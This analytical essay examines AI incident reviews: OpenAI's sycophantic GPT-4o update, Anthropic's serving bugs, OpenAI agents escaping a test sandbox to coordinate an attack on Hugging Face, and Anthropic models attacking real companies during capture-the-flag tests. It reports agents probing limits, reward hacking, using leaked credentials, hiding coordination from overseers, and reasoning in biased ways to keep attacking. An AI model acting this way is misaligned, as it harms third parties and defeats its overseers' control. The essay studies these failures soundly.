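OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between good test results and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". It also says the testers had been "hinting at something important". OpenAI wrote both phrases after it knew the result, so they don't establish whether the decision was poor given the evidence available on 24 April.

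Some of that evidence supports OpenAI's decision. The testers felt that something was wrong but had not identified what, while the company's measurements were consistent. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, so this was a familiar kind of decision. It could also reverse the release quickly, which limited the harm a mistake could do.

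Other evidence that OpenAI had at the time also counts against the decision. The company used expert testers to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to discount the testers. Its staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it.

The users' response in the A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would therefore tend to do well in the test. OpenAI's staff could have noticed this overlap between the reward and the test before launch.

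A tester's unease should count for more when testers are rarely uneasy about sound updates. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious flaw and that testers object to 80% of the flawed ones. If they also object to 10% of the sound ones, an update they object to has a 47% chance of being flawed. If they object to 60% of the sound ones, the chance is only 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers objected this time or how often they had objected before.

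Given what OpenAI knew at the time, its decision to launch the update looks weak, though less obviously wrong than "the wrong call" suggests. Without giving up the update, the company could have delayed it and asked the uneasy testers to find examples of what bothered them. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers. The lack of a sycophancy test was arguably a bigger mistake, because such a test could have measured what the testers only vaguely sensed.

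OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B results looked good.

The sycophancy test would have been worth having whatever happened in April. OpenAI's decision to give testers' doubts more weight is harder to assess, because one case in which the testers were right does not show how often they are wrong. Aiyer and colleagues cite research showing that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. OpenAI could guard against the same mistake by counting how many sound updates its new rule delays.

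### Anthropic's three faults

OpenAI had made one identifiable launch decision. In August 2025, Anthropic had to decide, more gradually, how seriously to take users who said that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and hardware that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
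| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 4 and 12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, and Anthropic could not easily tell the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong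 server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a flawed step may not lead to a wrong final answer. It also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. If a model normally gets 80% of a 500-question test right, chance alone typically moves its score by almost two points, while a fault that ruins 0.8% of the answers lowers it by less than one. Anthropic would need at least 10,000 questions to detect such a drop with reasonable confidence.

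The tests also had to run on the servers that customers were using. A model can pass every test on a correctly configured server while some customers' requests go to servers configured differently. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers, and it expects these tests to catch faults like the misrouting.

The overlap between the faults made them even harder to diagnose. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different types of hardware, so together they looked like random deterioration with no single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

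Anthropic's account kept changing even after the investigation had begun. A notice that Willison quoted on 9 September described at least two separate bugs as resolved. Three days later, after noticing more user reports, Anthropic removed the code behind the compiler bug from another model, Claude Opus 3.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second, deeper bug. The workaround had accidentally protected users from that bug for eight months while nobody knew it existed, so this part of the history belongs under "Where we got lucky".

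Removing the patch looks like a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because the engineers had found a real cause and corrected it. The response to the complaints is easier to criticise. Waiting made sense in early August, when the fault affected less than 1% of requests. But complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The connection is obvious in hindsight, but at the time the change looked routine and the company had no clear way to match complaints to its recent changes. A reviewer could have found that flaw before any of the faults appeared, and Anthropic writes that it should have identified the gaps earlier.

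OpenAI and Anthropic both trusted scored tests over people who said something was wrong, and in both cases the people were right. These two cases are not enough to conclude that complaints should usually outweigh test results. When users complain about a model that is working properly, the company has little reason to publish a review, so the public mostly hears about cases in which the tests failed.

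### Records made before the outcome

Both companies had already learned the result when they published their accounts of what they had known, and memory is a poor guide to earlier beliefs. In early 1972, before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. *I Knew It Would Happen* points out that to improve their predictions, people must first check their old ones, which they have to either remember or reconstruct.

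A dated log like the one Otto recommends avoids this problem if staff write it before a launch or test and don't change it afterwards. They would record what they expected, how confident they were, what doubts anyone had raised, and what finding would make them stop. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff could have recorded how many testers were uneasy, the estimated chance of having to withdraw the update, and what user reaction would trigger a withdrawal. A reviewer could then have judged the launch without relying on anyone's memory.

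Reading such a record first may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people relied less on the outcome when the researchers drew their attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating.

Over many decisions, the records would also show whether the estimates were accurate. A company that gives each of 40 independent updates a 5% chance of needing withdrawal should expect to withdraw about two. If it withdraws eight, its estimates were almost certainly too low, because correct estimates would lead to eight or more withdrawals less than one time in a thousand.

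When a launch date is close and the test results look good, staff have reasons to explain away a late doubt. If they set stopping conditions earlier, they at least have to acknowledge any change to them. But staff may write conditions so vague that they never apply. They also have a reason not to record doubts, because a written doubt could become evidence against the company in a lawsuit.

No AI developer appears to publish a record of this kind, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a private one in these two reviews. OpenAI's promise to block launches over doubts it cannot measure comes closest to a stopping condition. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many testers have to object or how strongly, so it still has to decide that at each launch.

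System cards provide part of the record of what a developer knew when it released a model. They are dated and describe the safety tests before most of the consequences are known, though a test result is not a forecast of how the release will go. OpenAI produces them for big launches. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it disclosed that expectation only in the review it wrote after withdrawing the update.

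## How a review assigns causes

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the July breach, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and used an improvised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had to reconstruct the events and explain why they happened. A developer's remedies depend on that explanation. If the cause was a coincidence, little needs to change. If it was a flaw in a supplier's software, the flaw needs to be repaired. But if the company's own training taught its models to look for ways out, they will probably find others after the repair.

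### OpenAI's explanations

The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal.

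Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI gives two more explanations. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running another firm's product, which had flaws that nobody knew about. Training had also rewarded the models for probing their surroundings. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, which the interface didn't let it set. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and earned a reward for using them to change the time.

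Of these explanations, a coincidence is chance and a supplier's unknown flaw is a circumstance, but persistence and probing are part of the models' disposition, which OpenAI shaped. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### Warnings before July

A true coincidence would have given little warning. OpenAI's own chronology contains several warnings.

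| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. | OpenAI describes no response. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
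| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the package server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. | Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the known weak points and resumed security tests on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. | Staff stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

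The July repairs failed within about a day of the restart. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board but did not know that agents would attack another company. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board. They closed the flaw the agents had used and restarted tests with a model that had been training while the earlier board and internet access existed.

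OpenAI conceded a mistake in its August blog post when it accepted that early signals should have led to an earlier response. In the technical report, it concedes only a missed opportunity, writing that the signals "could have triggered" an earlier response.

Agents had also turned to Hugging Face before. On 13 May, an agent that was missing a file searched the site with an access token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. On 26 May, agents used several such tokens to create material there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July attack, which happened in unrelated work. If the two are unconnected, agents under pressure to finish a task independently used other people's credentials on the same website more than once, which makes coincidence a weaker explanation.

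### Evidence from the tasks and the training

In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved (93%/198 against 7%/700). OpenAI also found that agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board, and it had given some agents far more computing time than its products allow.

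Impossible tasks and persistence clearly contributed, but neither was rare. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which would be about 270 tasks or more. Since only 198 tasks have never produced a correct answer, either the estimate is too high or models have sometimes obtained correct answers in ways the designers did not intend.

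OpenAI also writes that it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended in training runs as large as its own. Broken tasks are therefore normal in its work, and it had deliberately trained its models to persist. It also has a partial explanation for the messages between agents. It trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they extended this habit to channels it had not provided.

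The three events in the "confluence" were also causally linked. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to keep searching, and an agent that kept searching was more likely to find the board. As an invented example, suppose that each event has a one-in-ten chance. If they are independent, all three happen together one time in a thousand. If the impossible task still has a one-in-ten chance but makes a long search 80% likely, and a long search makes finding the board 50% likely, all three happen together one time in 25.

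The training record is even harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI searched the models' past reasoning and found that probing beyond the permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. These increases came before July, so bad luck that month cannot explain them.

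The rise in probing does not prove that the rewards caused it. OpenAI's graph of probing covers only part of one training run, and a model may probe more simply because it becomes more skilled during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR recommends ablation tests, in which investigators remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. If a model trained without the tasks that rewarded probing still probed as much, OpenAI would have to look for another cause. Such a test would be expensive, and OpenAI does not report having done one.

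### Improbable in its details, likely in kind

The incident's probability depends on how narrowly a reviewer describes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 agents each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding some way out. The chance that none succeeds is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%.

Suppose that an escape could unfold in 1,000 equally likely ways, each with its own flaw, stolen password and victim, and each with only about a 0.2% chance of occurring. An investigator who reconstructs the sequence that did occur will rightly find it extraordinary. But if the investigator concludes that the escape itself was a freak event, OpenAI will underestimate the risk of another, which will probably take a different route.

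The chance of some escape changes quickly with the risk per run:

| Chance of escape per run | Chance of at least one escape in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |

OpenAI would have needed a risk per run below about one in 390,000 to keep the overall chance below 5%. The number of runs in this example is realistic. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards, though it withheld the exact figure.

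The calculation depends on two assumptions that OpenAI's tests did not quite meet. The first is that a way out exists. If there were a 50% chance that the server had no usable flaw, the chance of an escape could not exceed 50%, even with a million agents. But agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in that server between 26 June and 13 July, so the environment was never very likely to be sealed.

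The calculation also treats the agents as independent, but the message board connected them. About 1,200 agents used the board and some 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents relied on what a few had discovered, so these were not 700 separate escapes. Sharing discoveries affected the scale of the attack more than the chance that at least one agent would escape. The first hours are better evidence of that chance, because on 8 July two agents or groups of agents started message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the later one did not know about the earlier one.

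Chance still helped determine which agent got out, which exposed passwords it came across, and how far the attack went. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until 13 July.

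OpenAI also discovered its own role partly by luck. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July came from agent activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face passwords, and the two companies realised that they might be looking at the same incident. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that day, the company might have taken much longer to find out. A postmortem in Google's format would list both this and the sudden stop on 12 July under "Where we got lucky".

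### What the outside investigators could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

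The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had investigated. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers also asked whether the nature of the test had contributed. They therefore examined the circumstances as a possible cause, but not OpenAI's training or decisions. Six days would not have been enough to examine everything, so the limits need not have been meant to protect OpenAI. Still, the public has only the company's own account of the training and the missed warnings, which is at least believable because it is unflattering.

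In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a forum copy of the investigators' report, one reader blames OpenAI for these restrictive terms. The reader wants a neutral party to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents in the United States. Wijk and colleagues say that knowing a company might not invite outsiders again after a bad experience influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

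Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI mainly about motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate.

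Learning about the scorer mattered to the agents because, within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a string obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings and received perfect scores.

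The attack therefore happened partly because the agents misunderstood the scorer. If they had understood it, they would probably have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have recorded an excellent test result. The models would have been just as disposed to cheat, but a review that starts only when something goes wrong would not have examined that case.

The agents' reasoning also counts against the idea that they misunderstood their limits. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". That reason closely matches two of the events in the confluence OpenAI described. Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A few considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that tried.

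Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Most of them had come to the board looking for a way to cheat, so this does not mean that 90% of all OpenAI's agents would attack a company. Most of the tens of thousands of agents launched that week never used the board, and many of those had tasks they could solve.

The investigators' method adds some uncertainty. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classification of motives, which required more judgement.

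### Security failure or misalignment?

In an October 2026 CSO Online article, security practitioners blame neglected basic security practices. OpenAI's account gives this view some support. Many research jobs shared one password for the package server, which let agents build the message board in May without exploiting any software flaw, so unknown flaws cannot explain how their cooperation began. OpenAI removed the shared password from new jobs within about two days of the July outage and cut off all agent access to the server after 20 July, steps it could evidently have taken earlier.

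OpenAI responds that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time. Some research needed software packages or web pages, and every restriction makes some work harder. This is a reasonable defence of the original design, but it is much less convincing for the period after 27 June, when responders had seen agents use the server to communicate and to move through the network.

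Other researchers think security was only part of the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot". That description makes sense only if the incident revealed something lasting about the models.

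The two sides are partly arguing about two probabilities that multiply to give the risk of an escape. An agent has to try to get out, and its environment has to let it. If 1% of agents try and 1% of those succeed, the risk is one in 10,000 per run, which gives the 86% chance of an escape in 20,000 runs. Making attempts ten times rarer, or ten times less likely to succeed, reduces this to 18%, and doing both reduces it to 2%. Fixing either the security or the misalignment would have prevented the incident, so it is pointless to ask which one caused more than half of it.

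The number of future escapes will depend on how often agents try to escape and what share of those attempts containment stops. More capable agents will find more flaws, so the same containment will stop a smaller share. Reducing the number of attempts helps even where nobody has noticed a flaw. But a model that seems well behaved may attempt an escape in a situation its developers never tested, which is a good reason to keep improving containment as well.

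OpenAI can be criticized for treating misalignment too prosaically, as a series of separate faults. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. A patch removes one opportunity to cheat, but it may leave the model just as inclined to look for another. Developers will always set some impossible tasks by accident, and they will keep training persistent models because persistence is useful. If those conditions are permanent, a plan that depends on avoiding them will fail, and the model itself has to stop when it runs out of permitted options.

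OpenAI's published plans address part of this objection. In its August blog post, OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one and says its priority is general techniques. It is expanding the use of scoring procedures that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the technical report, it also promises audits to find unfamiliar kinds of failure and says its current monitoring would have caught the July activity. Rewarding safe stopping addresses the models' disposition directly, but it is not known whether this works outside the situations used in training, and OpenAI's report contains no measurement of it.

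### Self-serving attribution

A company that investigates itself has a stake in which cause it finds. Psychologists call it *self-serving attribution* when people credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure. Letters to shareholders are a good place to look for this bias, because managers write them in good years and bad.

Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, analysed 181 letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974. Managers were more likely to attribute bad results than good ones to external, temporary causes beyond their control. They may have wanted to protect their reputations, or they may have sincerely expected their plans to succeed and so looked for something unusual when the plans failed. The evidence in the letters was not clearly stronger for either explanation.

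Salancik and Meindl (1984), in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*, followed 18 American companies over 18 years. Managers of companies with erratic results took responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of steady companies did, and they were reluctant to blame outside events. Salancik and Meindl interpret this as an attempt by managers with little real control to look as if they had it, so accepting blame can also serve a company's interests.

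OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected confluence of events" presents the cause as temporary and hard to control, which fits the pattern that Bettman and Weitz found. In a heading of the same report, OpenAI states that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", which credits the company's design even though that design had failed. OpenAI also stresses that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models, and it presents the attack as a turning point that every organisation should prepare for. Since the attackers were OpenAI's own models, emphasising their power makes the failure to contain them look more excusable and the company's technology more impressive.

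The report's account of what people did is its least developed part. OpenAI explains in detail why agents probed their surroundings, but not why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why what a team saw in May did not reach the leaders who needed to know. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

Other parts of the report don't fit the pattern. OpenAI disclosed that probing had increased during its own training, that staff had allowed a suspicious test to continue, and that leaders had lacked important information. These causes are internal, and most were within the company's control. OpenAI also described the agents' attack on its own systems, which it didn't need to mention to explain the Hugging Face breach. It let outsiders read unredacted transcripts as well.

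Salancik and Meindl's results are a reason not to treat these admissions as purely candid. OpenAI follows them with a long plan of action, and together they convey that the company is back in control. OpenAI also had lawyers involved in the response and could expect lawsuits, so some of the wording may reflect legal caution more than belief. The admissions can still be accurate even if they help OpenAI's reputation.

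One report about one failure cannot establish a self-serving pattern, because that requires comparing how a company explains its failures with how it explains its successes. Readers can still check whether OpenAI applies its explanation consistently. If the tests failed in July because of an unlucky combination of events, earlier tests may have gone well only because that combination had not yet occurred. OpenAI would then have to give up much of the confidence it had gained from those tests and any credit for the design of the environment.

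## Re-running an incident to measure the part of chance

To find out how much of an incident was luck, a reviewer would ideally repeat it under the same conditions and count how often it ended the same way. AI developers can come closer to this than plane crash investigators can, because if they have kept the model's weights and the transcript, they can restart the run from almost any point.

The fullest public example appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which came out on 9 September.

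### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests from the same partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library and later got into a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user data.
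- An internal research model lost its practice target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours. It broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work, and it went on to break into a third party's system.

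Only the research model decided to end its attack. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another upload, Opus 4.6 reached its text limit, and Opus 4.7 stopped when the company's server no longer responded. The harm in those three cases therefore depended partly on when something outside the model ended the run.

Anthropic re-ran parts of the first three incidents. It has examined the Opus 4.6 incident less closely, partly because that model came from a much older training process.

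### How resampling works

Resampling has four steps.

1. Investigators choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a decision they want to understand, and remove everything after it.
2. They leave the remaining text as it was, or they edit it. They might add a sign that a company is real, for example, or write the first sentence of the model's next piece of reasoning.
3. They let the model continue from there many times. For a single action, the model's output is enough. For several actions, something has to answer the model's commands, so Anthropic has a Claude model make up the replies.
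4. A language model grades each continuation on a fixed question, such as whether the attack stopped.

To measure luck, developers can re-run an incident from a chosen point without edits. The share of continuations that end like the original estimates how likely that ending was from that point. They can also test a proposed cause by editing that detail before re-running the incident, since the change in the share estimates how much the detail mattered.

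Re-running an incident has weaknesses at each step. The made-up replies may differ from what the real systems would have sent. The model also starts from a text that already contains hundreds of its own actions, so a rerun may go badly partly because the model is continuing what it was doing. A rerun from action 1,238 estimates the chance that the model stops, given the first 1,237 actions, but a fresh run might never have reached that point.

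Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is slightly too strict will usually be too strict in both. It advises more caution with a single rate from a single grader, and its best-known result is one of these rates.

### The research model's retreat

In July, Anthropic listed the research model's behaviour among its reasons for "cautious optimism", because this model, its most recent, had stopped when it realised that the environment was real. But it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident.

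For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model at the point where it had recognised the company, then let it take up to ten more actions.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
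| Model's reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

Judging by the first row, the retreat looks mostly like luck. When re-run from the same point with the same evidence available, the model carried on about 17 times for every time it stopped.

In the last row, the model stopped every time its reasoning contained the inserted statement that the target was real. This suggests that chance mainly affected whether the model reached that conclusion, and had much less effect on whether it acted on it. That is a better disposition than the 5.5% alone suggests, though a model that rarely draws the right conclusion is still dangerous. The inserted statement may also have been blunter than anything the model would have written itself.

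The neutral statement raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. Inserting any text seems to change what the model does somewhat, whatever the text says, so 14% is the fairer baseline for the other two inserted statements.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of reruns, which matters for the small rates. Three stops in 55 reruns would give 5.5%, and so would 11 in 200. With 55 reruns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, and with 200, from about 3% to 10%. The 0% for the fictitious company is also hard to interpret without the number of reruns. If the edit had no effect, 20 reruns would still produce no stops about a third of the time, but 200 reruns almost never would.

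Chance played a smaller part in the model's earlier mistake. Before attacking anyone, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, which suggests that the error was typical of the model, unlike the rescue.

To test the design of the exercise, Anthropic made another edit, telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it could justify stopping. When reruns started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. A working exit might have prevented this incident, and perhaps also the one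 in which Opus 4.6 tried eight times to leave. The developer decided whether to offer an exit, so part of what looks like the model's recklessness came from how Anthropic and its partner had set up the test.

### Would it have stopped later?

A model with a low chance of stopping within ten actions can still be likely to stop eventually. If it has a 5.5% chance of stopping in each window of ten actions, whatever happened in earlier windows, its chance of still being active after *n* windows is 0.945 to the power of *n*. This falls to one half after about 12 windows, or roughly 120 actions. After 40 windows, there is about a 90% chance that the model has stopped.

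The calculation assumes that the windows are independent. Anthropic warns that the model's decisions may be largely correlated, in which case the model could plausibly continue indefinitely. Suppose that the model never stops in half the runs and has an 11% chance of stopping in each window in the other half. On average, 5.5% of all runs still stop in the first window, but at least half never stop. In the extreme case, the 5.5% of runs that stop in the first window are the only ones that ever stop.

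| Further actions | Stopped, if windows are independent | Stopped, if half the runs can never stop | Stopped, if only the first window matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 49% | 38% | 5.5% |
| 400 | 90% | 50% | 5.5% |

Ten-action reruns cannot distinguish these possibilities because all three predict the same result, but reruns of a few hundred actions could. Anthropic does not report any reruns of that length from this point and says it is unsure which possibility is most likely.

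Anthropic's experiments with reminders give some support to the pessimistic view. Anthropic inserted a message into Mythos 5's transcript saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. If each further action makes the next one more likely, the windows are not independent, and a model that has continued for a while is less likely to stop than the simple calculation implies.

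Momentum can also break when a run becomes too long for a model to read at once and the software replaces the earlier text with a summary. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting the possibility fell to nearly zero after the first summary, then rose to about 40% after the second. How long a model persists may therefore depend partly on what a summary happens to include.

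### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. On 30 July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic thought they had believed this, "arguably reasonably".

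By 31 August, Anthropic had expanded its explanation to include the models' behavior. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep their original belief, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

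The September assessment calls the two problems *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. It also withdraws part of the July account. Anthropic writes that it should have avoided "making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said it believed. It attributes these claims to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which had limited the first analysis.

Anthropic still accepts part of the operational explanation, that the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended. The July report was wrong mainly in treating the models' behaviour as a fairly natural response to false information.

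The strongest evidence against that view comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real. Anthropic found only three cases in which the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet.

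Anthropic gives the three cases as 1% of all actions, but the run had 1,881 actions and three is about 1% of 270, so the percentage apparently covers only some of them. The comparison with 79% is also uneven, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original model was volunteering its thoughts. That difference could explain why the original so often didn't mention the matter, but not why it called so many outputs simulated.

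A better defence of the model is that it had a reason to think it was in a simulation, which the copies lacked. Its instructions had ruled out internet access, and the July report notes that security exercises commonly include realistic details. Suppose these facts initially made a simulation 99 times as probable as the real internet, and that each new sign was twice as probable on the real internet. Seven independent signs would then make the real internet the more probable explanation. The signs were not independent, since a good imitation of the internet would produce many of them together, so a careful observer might have needed far more than seven. But Mythos 5 had hundreds of outputs to consider and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

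Resampling also suggested that the model's stated belief did not control its actions. Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack. Adding signs of the real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, it should have acted outside the exercise less often after the edit.

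The attack stopped only when Anthropic added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet. The model then abandoned its original route in every rerun, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Questions during the run gave similar results. Soon after Mythos 5 chose its plan, it admitted in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems, but this fell to about 15% by action 250. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. It was twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

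Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of those, one tool's output described the environment as real. This tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

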